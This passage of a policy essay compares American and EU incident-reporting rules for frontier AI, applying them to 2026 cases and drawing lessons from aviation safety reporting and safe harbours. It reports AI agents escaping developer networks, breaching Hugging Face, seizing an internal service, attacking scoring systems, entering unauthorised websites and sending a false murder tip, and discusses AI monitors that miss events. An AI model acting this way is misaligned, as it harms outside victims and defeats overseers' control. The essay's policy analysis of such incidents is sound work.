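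The newer laws in Illinois and New York cut the main deadline to 72 hours and keep the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. They also change when the deadline starts to run. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes the trigger in Illinois as learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and New York's rule is similar. A company that is still investigating would find it harder to argue that it had no reason to believe an incident had occurred than to argue, under California's law, that it hadn't yet "discovered" one.

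The Medicare breach shows how much the deadlines could matter if the definitions were wider. OpenAI's security team had recorded the case by 12 August. Counting from that date, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August and California's 15-day limit on 27 August, but OpenAI did not email Services Australia until 10 September. Even with wider definitions, a report under any of these laws would have gone to an American state agency. None of the three reporting rules requires a developer to warn the organisation whose computers its agents have entered, unless that organisation is the appropriate authority in an emergency.

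Illinois developers will report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. New York's reports will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. According to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation, including a failure to report, and up to $3 million for each later one. New York also doesn't count falls in share prices as property damage, so they can't help an incident reach the billion-dollar threshold.

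#### What California will learn

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. It may pass reports to other parts of state government or to federal officials. From January 2027, it must also produce an annual summary, with the details anonymised and combined.

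That first summary may contain very little about the breakouts. This is awkward for SB 53, which Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trust but Verify* as a law meant to collect evidence. Their study for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, looks at how California should put the law into practice. They argue that policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by giving later legislators evidence to work from. Ziosi and colleagues say that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how to triage it.

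The law's own review process may not improve its definition of a critical safety incident. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes needed to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this requirement does not cover the definition of an incident.

### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has two sets of reporting duties. One, in Article 55, covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". These providers must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

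Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers must report serious incidents to national market regulators, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent in a training run is not a high-risk system in this sense, so any duty to report the 2026 breakouts would come from Article 55.

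Article 3(49) defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition sets a much lower threshold than California's definition of catastrophic risk. One death is enough, and infringing someone's rights can count without any physical injury. But the harm must have happened, so the definition excludes near misses.

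It is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach counts as a serious incident. Fischer and Presta, citing an analysis in Lawfare, say that it arguably does not, because it caused none of the listed harms. The best counterargument is probably that stolen credentials and copied source code amount to serious harm to property. The European Commission includes cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents in its guidelines, which would settle the question if the guidelines were binding.

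The general-purpose AI code of practice adopts the Commission's position. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has signed it. The code also sets the deadlines that Article 55 lacks. After learning that its model was involved in an incident, a developer should send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It should then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

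Cybersecurity breaches include the theft of model weights, even by the model itself. A European regulator could therefore expect to hear within a week about a theft that California's weights rule would not cover until it hurt someone. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI discovered the link on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July.

Euronews reported in October that the AI Office was inquiring into OpenAI's disclosure of the breach. The inquiry is an early test of the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. That power began only on 2 August, after the breach. The Office may have to decide whether OpenAI was required to report the breach. If the breach was not a serious incident, OpenAI's notice was voluntary, and Article 55 gives the Office little basis for objecting to what the notice left out. If it was a serious incident, other developers will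 want to know how much detail the Office expects and how soon.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
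| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | In force; inquiry into OpenAI open |

### Control incidents in the federal guidance

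NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. Those limits can be implicit, which matters because no operator can list everything an agent should leave alone. A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or use.

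A control incident does not have to involve hacking. The guidance mentions agents that move physical machinery without authority, contact outsiders or make financial transactions. The NSA's press release (2026) gives more familiar examples: getting round network restrictions, moving sensitive data and exploiting vulnerabilities to break into systems. But it describes control incidents as having "real-world impacts", which could mislead a company into thinking that an event confined to its own network does not count. OpenAI's agents, for instance, met the fuller definition when they took over an internal service in early July, whether or not anyone outside noticed.

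The guidance also covers near misses, a broad category that probably includes an agent's blocked attempt to reach the internet and the discovery of an unsecured route that no agent has yet used.

#### Why instructions matter

An action counts as instructed if the operator or an attacker directed it. The guidance excludes actions that follow commands hidden in material an agent reads, and actions by a model that somebody deliberately built with a backdoor.

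Excluding cases where an attacker hijacked the agent makes sense if the purpose is to find out why agents misbehave. In those cases, the urgent job is to find the attacker and shut them out, and security teams already have procedures for that. When nobody told the agent to do what it did, the cause is more likely to be its training, its task or its controls. Mixing the two kinds of case would make it harder to see whether agents were becoming more or less reliable.

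The line is harder to draw in practice. Google's Gemini entered three companies' websites during a hacking test, so Google could argue that it was following instructions to attack and merely hit the wrong targets. The better reading is that these were control incidents, because nobody had authorised attacks on those companies. The guidance also gives "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error" as an example of what a control incident could involve, so a badly configured test would not be a complete excuse. Google's view that the model was not misaligned would not settle the question either, because the definition does not depend on the agent's motives.

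#### Notification and severity

The guidance has ten practices in five stages, from preparation to reporting. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Companies that followed them would inform victims as well as officials, which the state laws generally do not require, but a company can ignore all three without breaking the law. Another practice is to open a channel for outsiders to report control incidents to the company. If Hugging Face had suspected OpenAI, it could have used such a channel before anyone at OpenAI knew whose agents were behind the attack.

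State law could give the guidance more force. California may let developers satisfy its reporting rule by following a federal standard instead, and a guidance document can qualify if its reporting standards are at least equivalent to the state's. A developer that chose this route but failed to meet the federal standard would break California law. New York and Illinois have similar provisions, though Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits. But few companies would choose the October guidance, because they would have to report many more events.

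The guidance lacks a way of ranking those events. It says that severity may depend on what the agent did and how far it affected internal or external systems, and that some of the practices may apply only to the more severe incidents. But NIST, NSA and CISA leave "Incident Severity Scores" to future work, and advise each organisation to establish its own indicators, criteria and scores in the meantime. Two companies could therefore give the same kind of escape different ratings, and a government receiving both reports would have no common scale for comparing them.

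### Three events under each definition

The table compares the definitions by applying each to the Hugging Face breach, the 20 visa applications that Claude filed on a live government site, and the agent that tried and failed to reach the internet from OpenAI's network on 8 May. Apart from the California officials' finding on Hugging Face, the answers are interpretations of the texts, not official rulings.

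| Definition | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications | Failed attempt of 8 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident (California; New York and Illinois nearly identical) | No, according to California officials | No: no injury, and no sign of deception aimed at the developer | No: no harm |
| Serious incident (EU AI Act, Article 3(49)) | Doubtful: depends mainly on harm to property | No: none of the listed harms | No: no harm |
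| Serious incident as the Commission's guidelines and the EU code read it | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach | No: no break-in | No: no breach |
| Control incident (federal guidance, voluntary) | Yes | Probably: unauthorised contact with an outside party, if "significant" | No: the controls held |
| Near miss (federal guidance, voluntary) | No: it went further | Only if the actions were not "significant" | Yes |

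The visa applications prompted the Super Intelligence Force to demand that companies disclose incidents immediately, yet none of these laws would have required Anthropic to report the applications. The Force has asked for much broader reporting than any legislature has so far required.

### The case for a lower threshold

One argument for reporting less harmful events is that luck affects how much harm a failure causes. The damage an agent does after it escapes depends on what it happens to reach. Claude's false murder tip ended up in a spam filter, but a similar message to a less careful police force could have sent officers to an innocent person's door. A threshold based on harm would treat these as different kinds of event, even though the failure inside the company and the repair would have been the same.

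The other argument for requiring reports of control incidents is that authorities would learn of problems earlier. Agents had reached the open internet from OpenAI's network by 26 May, 46 days before they got into Hugging Face's production systems. An internal team noticed some of this when it happened. If the law had covered control incidents, OpenAI would have had to tell an authority while there was still time to ask what the agents were looking for. Officials might not have asked. But OpenAI's staff treated the events mainly as faults to patch, and an outsider who had seen similar reports from other companies might have been more willing to look for a common cause.

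People remember the attempt of 8 May because of what followed, but most blocked attempts presumably lead nowhere. The federal guidance tells developers to design their security assuming that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". If that is right, a duty to report every near miss would produce many notices about controls that had worked. The argument for individual reports is much stronger once an agent has got past a control, as it had by late May.

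*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a reporting threshold that doesn't require harm to have occurred. Before releasing a frontier system to the public, a developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the system is safe enough to release. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then coordinate containment and investigate the cause.

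Suppose OpenAI had claimed that its agents could not reach the internet. When they succeeded in doing so in May, OpenAI would have had to report it at once. The failed attempt on 8 May would not have contradicted the claim, so OpenAI would not have had to report it unless it had also claimed that its agents would not try. The threshold would therefore depend on the reasons the company had given for trusting its system. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* defends this approach by analogy with a company's cybersecurity team. A definition that is too narrow misses attacks, one that is too wide creates unnecessary work, and one that is too complicated gives attackers more time while staff decide whether it applies.

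The weakness is that developers would write the claims. A company that promised only "reasonable safeguards" would have few incidents to report, so the government would need to reject vague claims before release. The proposal also ties the case to public release, but the agents in the main events of 2026 were still being trained or tested. Companies would need to write a similar set of claims before starting a risky training run.

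#### Deployers and open models

Widening the definition will not help if the person who sees an incident has no duty to report it. The three state laws place that duty on the company that trained the model. California legislators chose to encourage, but not require, reports about models below the frontier. A business that deploys another company's agent has no duty to report under these laws, even if it alone can see what the agent did.

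The number of such agents is growing fast. Matias and Zhang say that half of the agents people had downloaded by early 2026 were designed to work in unconstrained environments, and that most could do things like browse the web or control a computer. Muse, the agent system that Meta released in September, quickly reached more than four million users. Such an agent is much more likely to send a payment to the wrong person than to attack a software company, but the loss may still be serious for the person whose money it was.

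Imposing the full set of duties on all these users would be excessive. A small firm cannot analyse a model's training or recognise most near misses, though it can usually tell that its agent has deleted a customer's files. Deployers could reasonably be required to report only significant uninstructed actions that affect someone outside their organisation. They would report these to both the developer and an authority. Similarly, the AI Act already requires deployers of high-risk systems to inform the provider and the regulator when they identify a serious incident.

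In the United States, the division of labour is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. Its subjects for future work include clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users, and better ways to share information about incidents.

Requiring deployers to report incidents would only partly solve the problem that open models raise, because it would mainly reveal accidents. A criminal who used a computer worm like the one University of Toronto researchers demonstrated would not report it. The attack would not be a control incident either, because someone would have instructed the worm to spread. The government has to rely on victims and security firms to learn of such attacks, as it does with other malicious software.

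### How many reports a government can use

Each of these extensions would bring in more reports, and the number may already be large without them. Johnson (2026) writes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at the frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because people cannot read so much data. A person or a program will have to decide which flagged events deserve attention.

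Deciding which events to report is difficult because even a filter with low error rates can pass on mostly harmless events. Suppose, for example, that monitoring tools flag 10,000 events in a year, of which ten are serious. A filter catches 90% of the serious events and wrongly passes on 5% of the 9,990 harmless ones, which is about 500. Investigators then receive around 509 cases, of which nine are serious.

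| | Serious | Not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events flagged | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Left after one filter | 9 | about 500 | about 509 |
| Left after a second filter with the same error rates | about 8 | about 25 | about 33 |

Fewer than one case in 50 is therefore a real emergency. If each case took a day to check, the work would occupy two or three people for a year, which a government could easily afford. But a serious report could wait behind dozens of trivial ones, and investigators who had dismissed 50 cases in a row might not read the next one carefully.

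Lowering the threshold carelessly would make this worse. If ten times as many events entered the system and none of the extra ones were serious, the filter would pass about 5,000 cases, with the same nine emergencies among them. Catching every serious event instead of 90% would add only one more true case. Reducing the false alarm rate would help investigators far more, which is why a clear definition matters so much.

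A second filter helps a great deal, provided it makes different mistakes from the first. In the example, it leaves about 33 cases, roughly a quarter of them serious, but misses about one more serious event. If both filters were similar AI models, they might well misjudge the same cases, and the second would add much less. The federal guidance warns against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems, and the experts who spoke to Johnson favoured combining human oversight, technical controls and AI.

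If the companies run the filter, the government has far less to read, but it will never hear about the serious event that the filter missed. Random checks of the discarded events would seldom find it. In the example, an inspector who examined 500 of them would have about a 5% chance of finding it. Inspectors would learn more by testing the filter on cases whose answers they already knew.

These numbers support a lower threshold for some events but not a single rule for all of them. A control incident should require a short notice, within days at most, if an agent has reached someone else's system, got onto a network that its operator had closed to it, or taken over part of its developer's own infrastructure. Staff can usually establish those facts before they know the cause or the extent of the harm. One notice could cover every agent involved in the same failure, even if there were 700 attackers.

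Near misses could go into a periodic summary. Large developers in California must already send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, and Illinois and New York have similar rules. Adding counts and brief descriptions of near misses would take little extra work, and a sudden rise in the count could reveal something that no single report would. Microsoft's proposal divides reporting in a similar way.

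Under rules like these, OpenAI would have listed the failed attempt of 8 May in a quarterly summary. It would have sent separate notices about the escapes later that month and about the takeover of its internal service. It discovered the takeover on 5 July, three days before agents got back onto the open internet.

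## Whether companies will report failures that could be used against them

A lower threshold will not help much if companies make their notices as vague as they can. As Hoefer describes it, a candid report may set out exactly what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short. Other developers need those facts to avoid the same failure, but a plaintiff or prosecutor can use them to show that the company was careless. The company's lawyers therefore have good reason to prefer a report that is late, short and vague, or no report at all.

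The late disclosures of 2026 are consistent with the worry that companies will hold back failures that could be used against them, but they do not prove it. Some of the delay had nothing to do with legal risk. Anthropic, for example, was slow to notice its model's false murder tip. Poor monitoring does not explain why OpenAI was slow to write to Services Australia, but the company may have wanted to finish investigating first.

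### When silence is cheaper

A simple model shows what a government can change. Suppose a company has discovered a failure that nobody outside knows about. Reporting it would cost the company R, which includes legal exposure, lost business and staff time. If the company says nothing, there is a probability p that someone else will bring the failure to light, and the company will then have to pay L. A company that cares only about money will report when

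R < p × L

Suppose, with invented figures, that reporting a failure would cost a company $10 million (R), while hiding it carries a 20% chance (p) of getting caught and losing $40 million (L). The expected cost of staying silent is 20% of $40 million, or $8 million, which is $2 million less than the cost of reporting. The company therefore keeps quiet, even though getting caught would cost it four times as much as reporting.

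| | Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery | Cost if caught | Expected cost of silence | Does the company report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10m | 20% | $40m | $8m | No |
| Immunity removes $4m of legal exposure | $6m | 20% | $40m | $8m | Yes |
| New $15m fine for concealment | $10m | 20% | $55m | $11m | Yes |
| Better detection | $10m | 30% | $40m | $12m | Yes |
| New $15m fine for the failure itself, reported or not | $25m | 20% | $55m | $11m | No |

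Immunity can remove only the legal part of R, the cost of reporting. If legal exposure made up just $1 million of the $10 million, and the rest came from the reaction of customers and investors, full immunity would lower the cost to $9 million and the company would still not report. A promise of confidentiality would help more in that case.

Fines can encourage or discourage reporting. A $15 million fine for the failure itself adds the full amount to the cost of reporting but, with a 20% chance of discovery, only $3 million to the expected cost of silence. It may well make companies more careful, which is its purpose, but it also gives them more reason to hide the failures that still happen. A fine for concealment doesn't have this side effect, but it has to be large. At the same chance of discovery, New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first failure to report adds $200,000 to the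 expected cost of silence, a tenth of the gap in the example.

It is even harder to get companies to report near misses, because outsiders can rarely detect them. If the chance of discovery is 1% and being caught would cost a company $5 million, staying silent has an expected cost of $50,000. The company will not file a report if doing so takes $100,000 in legal review and staff time. A government relying on penalties alone would have to raise the cost of being caught above $10 million for an event that harmed nobody, so it would be much easier to make reports cheap and safe to file.

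The model also assumes that the company knows about the failure. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by searching its own records, and it could have chosen not to. If every discovery brings a duty to report and a risk of punishment, a company may search less thoroughly. Reporting rules therefore need to come with rules for monitoring and logging, so that a company cannot protect itself by staying ignorant.

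Companies don't always behave as the model predicts. OpenAI emailed Services Australia about the breach, which nobody there seems to have noticed in the previous 12 weeks, and Anthropic itself told the State Department about the stray visa applications. Perhaps both companies expected the facts to come out eventually, or cared more about a reputation for candour than about avoiding one embarrassing story. But if a government relies on such motives, most of the reports it receives will come from the companies that have them.

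### How aviation persuaded pilots to report

American aviation faced the same problem in the 1970s. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, through cloud. When the controller cleared it for the approach, the crew thought they could descend to 1,800 feet at once, but that altitude was safe only closer to the airport. The plane flew into a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

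Investigators then learned that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the same high ground at night. The crew told United, which had recently set up an internal reporting programme, and the company warned its own pilots. The industry had no channel for passing the warning to other airlines, so TWA's pilots never heard it.

In the spring of 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme that promised limited immunity to people who reported. Pilots and others in the industry distrusted the offer because the FAA also wrote the rules and issued and revoked their licences. To report a violation, they had to trust that officials would not use the information elsewhere in the agency.

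The FAA's solution was to give up control of the reports. In August 1975 it arranged for NASA, which also does aviation research, to collect and analyse them. NASA understood aircraft and had no power to discipline pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the FAA still pays for most of it.

#### What happens to a report

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can send reports to ASRS. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form. At least two analysts read the report, looking first for any hazard that needs urgent attention, and may call the reporter with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing, keeping no copy.

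Before a report enters the database, staff remove the names of people and organisations and delete or blur dates, times and other details that might identify someone. NASA says ASRS has never exposed a reporter's identity.

If a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing chart or a badly marked taxiway, NASA can send an alert bulletin to the FAA, an airport, a manufacturer or anyone else who can fix it, but it cannot order the recipient to act. NASA sends a "for your information" notice about less urgent matters and discusses some cases with the FAA by telephone. A monthly newsletter, *Callback*, retells instructive reports for pilots.

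#### What the immunity covers

Pilots get two kinds of protection. FAA regulations forbid the agency to use an ASRS report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action. The FAA may still learn of the violation in some other way, for instance from radar, and can then make a formal finding against the pilot. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

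- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent a report to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

ASRS does not protect reports of accidents or crimes. NASA passes these reports on with the names still attached. Accident reports go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent body that investigates accidents, and reports of crimes go to the FAA and the Justice Department.

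This gives a pilot who has made an honest mistake a reason to report it rather than hide it. Filing takes perhaps half an hour, reveals nothing to the employer or the regulator, and offers protection if the FAA finds out anyway. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and has received more than 8,000 a month in recent years, or around 100,000 a year. The total has passed two million.

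Those numbers show that people trust the system, but they don't measure how often things go wrong. NASA warns that the reports are voluntary and that nobody can use them to calculate how common a type of event is. A pilot worried about a fine has more reason to file a report than one who saw something odd. Nobody can say how many accidents ASRS has prevented either, because better aircraft, training and radar made flying safer over the same decades.

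### Where the comparison with AI developers fails

ASRS protects individuals, while AI incident laws mostly rely on firms to report on themselves. Pilots gain little from misreading a clearance and could die as a result, so forgiving the mistake is unlikely to make them careless. A developer chooses how much to spend on safeguards and how fast to run its tests, and it can gain from taking risks that fall mainly on outsiders. If it expects forgiveness, it may spend less on safeguards.

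It is also harder to tell whether a company's failure was inadvertent. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, but its staff had reportedly warned about security months earlier. An engineer's slip in configuring a network is inadvertent in the FAA's sense, but a decision to run the test despite warnings looks more like negligence.

It would also be hard to keep companies anonymous. Thousands of pilots might have misread a clearance at a busy airport, but only a handful of companies could have run 700 agents in an attack on a platform for sharing AI models, and anyone who follows the news could probably guess which one did. Removing a company's name would protect it better if NASA's counterpart for AI shared the cause of an incident instead of describing the event. Developers can learn that agents given impossible tasks may attack the scoring system without learning whose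 agents did so.

The rule about previous violations would also cause problems. A careful pilot can go five years without the FAA finding a violation, but a developer running millions of tests might have several control incidents in a month and would lose its protection almost at once under a similar rule. Without some limit on repeated failures, though, a company could keep reporting the same fault and never be penalized for it. A limit on repeating the same kind of failure would make more sense.

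Aviation's exclusions would also rule out many of the cases people now cite when they call for an ASRS for AI. ASRS would protect someone who reported an incident like the failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May, but probably not someone who reported the Hugging Face breach, which a prosecutor could have charged as a crime if people had carried it out. An ASRS-style system therefore suits near misses and small control incidents much better than the events that made headlines.

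The easiest feature of aviation's reporting system to copy seems to be having an organization outside the regulator collect the reports, as NASA does. Companies would not have to wonder whether the official reading their report was also building a case against them. AI has no body with NASA's standing in aviation, but another organization could still keep the people who collect reports separate from those who punish.

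### Airlines that report on themselves

The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program is less famous but closer to what AI developers need. Since the early 1990s, it has let airlines and other regulated companies report their own violations without paying a fine. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the company must report it before the FAA finds out by other means. The company must also stop the violation immediately and agree to a comprehensive fix, which the FAA can check.

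These conditions deal with some of the differences between a pilot and a firm. The company gives its name, so the FAA can see whether it keeps making the same mistake. It gets nothing for reporting after the FAA has found out, so it has a reason to report quickly. It also has to repair the cause, which a pilot who reports to NASA does not have to do.

Southwest Airlines showed how such a scheme can go wrong. In March 2007 the airline disclosed that it had flown 46 Boeing 737s without mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks. It told the FAA it had stopped flying the planes, but some carried passengers for several more days. Later inspections found cracks in several of the planes. An FAA supervisor with close ties to the airline had let it use the disclosure programme, which would have spared it a fine. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. In 2008 the agency proposed a fine of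 $10.2 million, and Southwest later paid $7.5 million.

Critics of safe harbours can fairly cite this as an example of immunity protecting negligence. The written rules were sound, since they made immunity conditional on stopping at once, which Southwest had not done. But officials did not enforce that condition until outsiders forced them to. An AI safe harbour would face the same danger, perhaps a greater one, because very few people outside the companies can judge whether a developer has fixed the cause of an escape.

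### What Washington demands and what it offers

The US government has so far demanded reports from AI developers without adopting either of aviation's bargains. In a statement to Axios on 9 October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force called for immediate disclosure. The Force regards disclosing and remedying incidents as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

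In the model, the demand formally changes very little. There is no fine for concealment, so the penalty for being caught is unchanged, and the Force did not offer to reduce the consequences of reporting. In practice, companies may fear losing the administration's goodwill. That fear could be a strong incentive to report for a firm whose business depends on federal decisions, but it works best for events the government is likely to discover, such as the visa applications on its own website.

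The administration's other signals may have made reporting look riskier. A few days after the demand, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration's "embrace of legal liability" as a way to enforce AI safety and predicted conflicts over who would pay. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Force has set up separate subcommittees for incident reporting and law enforcement. The Force has not announced any barrier between them. A developer's lawyer could reasonably see this as the same problem pilots had with the FAA in 1975.

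The Force met again on 12 November. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Emil Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Separately, members discussed how to encourage the operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks "without fear of legal consequences". The discussion of legal consequences concerned these operators, not AI developers. EconoTimes stresses that the meeting produced no new rule or legal protection.

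#### The December memo

In a memo dated 7 December, the White House told agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on cybersecurity incidents and reporting (quoted in Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*) and to encourage companies to share information voluntarily. Citing Bloomberg, Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*, writes that agencies should spend the next 12 months on this and propose ways to reduce the liability that companies can face for reporting. The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose. Companies would still have to fix the vulnerabilities they report.

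The agencies have twelve months for this work, and no period of immunity has begun. A company that reports an incident now has only whatever protection existing law and each agency's policy provide.

Officials also did not write the memo mainly with runaway AI agents in mind. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Force, called it a message to "the owners and operators of our nation's critical infrastructure and other sectors", according to The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026). A company in Hugging Face's position, reporting an attack on itself, would clearly benefit, but it is less certain that a company in OpenAI's position would. OpenAI might argue that the July takeover of its own internal service was a cybersecurity incident as well as a control incident. The success of that argument would depend on how each agency wrote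 its policy, and it would be odd if a developer got protection for an attack on its own network but not for the attack on someone else's.

Agencies also have limited power to promise immunity. The FTC, for example, could agree not to use a voluntary report in its own cases, but only a statute could stop a state attorney general from suing or a customer from seeking compensation.

Congress has passed a narrower safe harbour, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability for certain kinds of monitoring and for sharing technical signs of cyber threats. Stan writes that the protections lapsed in January, but a law approved on 2 September revived or extended them until 11 December. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that 35 industry groups asked Congress in November to renew them.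 The News International describes the White House memo as a stopgap in case Congress does not. Even if the Act survives, it will not be a general safe harbour for AI incidents. It protects the sharing of data that helps others detect or block an attack, which does not include a developer's account of why it ignored its own alerts.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four days after the Force discussed reporting without fear. The Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state considers the attack on Hugging Face a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

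Whether an event was foreseeable depends heavily on what the company knew beforehand, and OpenAI has published a good deal about what it knew. Its technical report gives dates for events from the first escapes in May to the alerts that followed. These dates are useful to safety researchers, but they could also help a court decide whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests. Other developers' lawyers will surely notice this when they next advise on how much to publish.

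The case against suing is weaker than it may look, however. OpenAI did not volunteer news of the breach under a promise of protection, and Hugging Face had already announced it. Besides learning from failures, the public has an interest in making developers answer for the damage that their agents do to others. Without lawsuits or some other sanction, developers would bear little of that damage, and Fischer and Presta argue that companies mostly bear no responsibility at present. The federal computer fraud law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when an agent acted unprompted. A negligence claim does not require proof that anyone intended the attack.

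The suit's effect on future reports will depend on how California treats companies that come forward. If it pursues them just as it does companies that hide failures, it will raise the cost of reporting more than the expected cost of silence, as in the last row of the table. The state could avoid some of this by announcing that it will seek lower penalties from a developer that reports promptly, preserves its logs and warns the victims. It could do so without dropping the present case.

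### Protecting the report without protecting negligence

People who argue about safe harbours often mean different things by them. The promise can take at least four forms, and each removes a different part of the cost of reporting:

- **Confidentiality** keeps the report from the public, as California's law already does.
- **Use protection** stops an authority or a court from using the report as evidence, but lets them prove the same facts by other means.
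- **A penalty waiver** spares the company a fine even if the authority proves a violation.
- **Immunity from suit** also prevents victims from recovering their losses.

The objection that a safe harbour shelters negligence is strongest when the safe harbour grants immunity from lawsuits. Services Australia and the owners of the websites that Gemini entered did not agree to take part in a test. Making them pay for the damage so that other developers can learn from it would be unfair, and it would remove one of the developer's reasons to prevent the next escape. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed a much narrower protection.

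Use protection harms victims much less. American law does roughly this for air accidents. Parties to a lawsuit over a crash cannot use the NTSB's report on the probable cause as evidence, although courts do admit the factual findings of NTSB investigators. A similar rule for AI would protect a developer's analysis of its own mistakes but not its logs or emails. A victim would still have to obtain those records through the courts, which takes time and money, but would be no worse off than if the company had never written the analysis.

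It is hard to decide what counts as using a report, because investigators who read that the important messages date from early July then know where to look. The FAA's rule for ASRS covers both the report and information derived from it, which is generous but manageable when the penalty is a suspended licence. The same protection could cause serious trouble in a large corporate case. In 1990 an appeals court set aside Oliver North's convictions in the Iran-Contra affair because witnesses might have drawn on testimony he had given Congress under immunity. A developer could similarly report everything it knew and then argue that all the later evidence came from its report. Legislators could prevent this by stating that logs and other records made before the report remain usable, no matter how they were found.

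Penalty waivers are easier to defend when they come with conditions like those the FAA imposes on airlines. A developer could lose its waiver if it reported late, misled the authority, failed to warn a victim or let the same kind of failure recur after promising to fix it. OpenAI's repairs in early July didn't last, so they would have been a poor basis for leniency under that last condition. Given how the FAA's supervisor dealt with Southwest, someone other than the official who granted the waiver should check the repair.

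GovAI's recommendation to *pilot* safe harbours is sensible because nobody knows how much of an AI company's reluctance to report comes from fear of the law and how much from fear of embarrassment. If it is mostly embarrassment, waiving fines will produce few extra reports. A trial limited to near misses and control incidents that reached nobody outside the company would help show which fear matters more, while putting very little compensation at risk.

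### Employees who report when the company does not

Better detection encourages companies to report without forgiving anyone, and a company's own staff are among the people best placed to provide it. In the example, a company would find it cheaper to report if it believed an employee might come forward and so put the chance of discovery at 30% instead of 20%, even if no employee ever did. Detection matters even where a safe harbour exists. In the Southwest case, it took two inspectors to reveal that the airline had not done what it agreed to do in return for protection.

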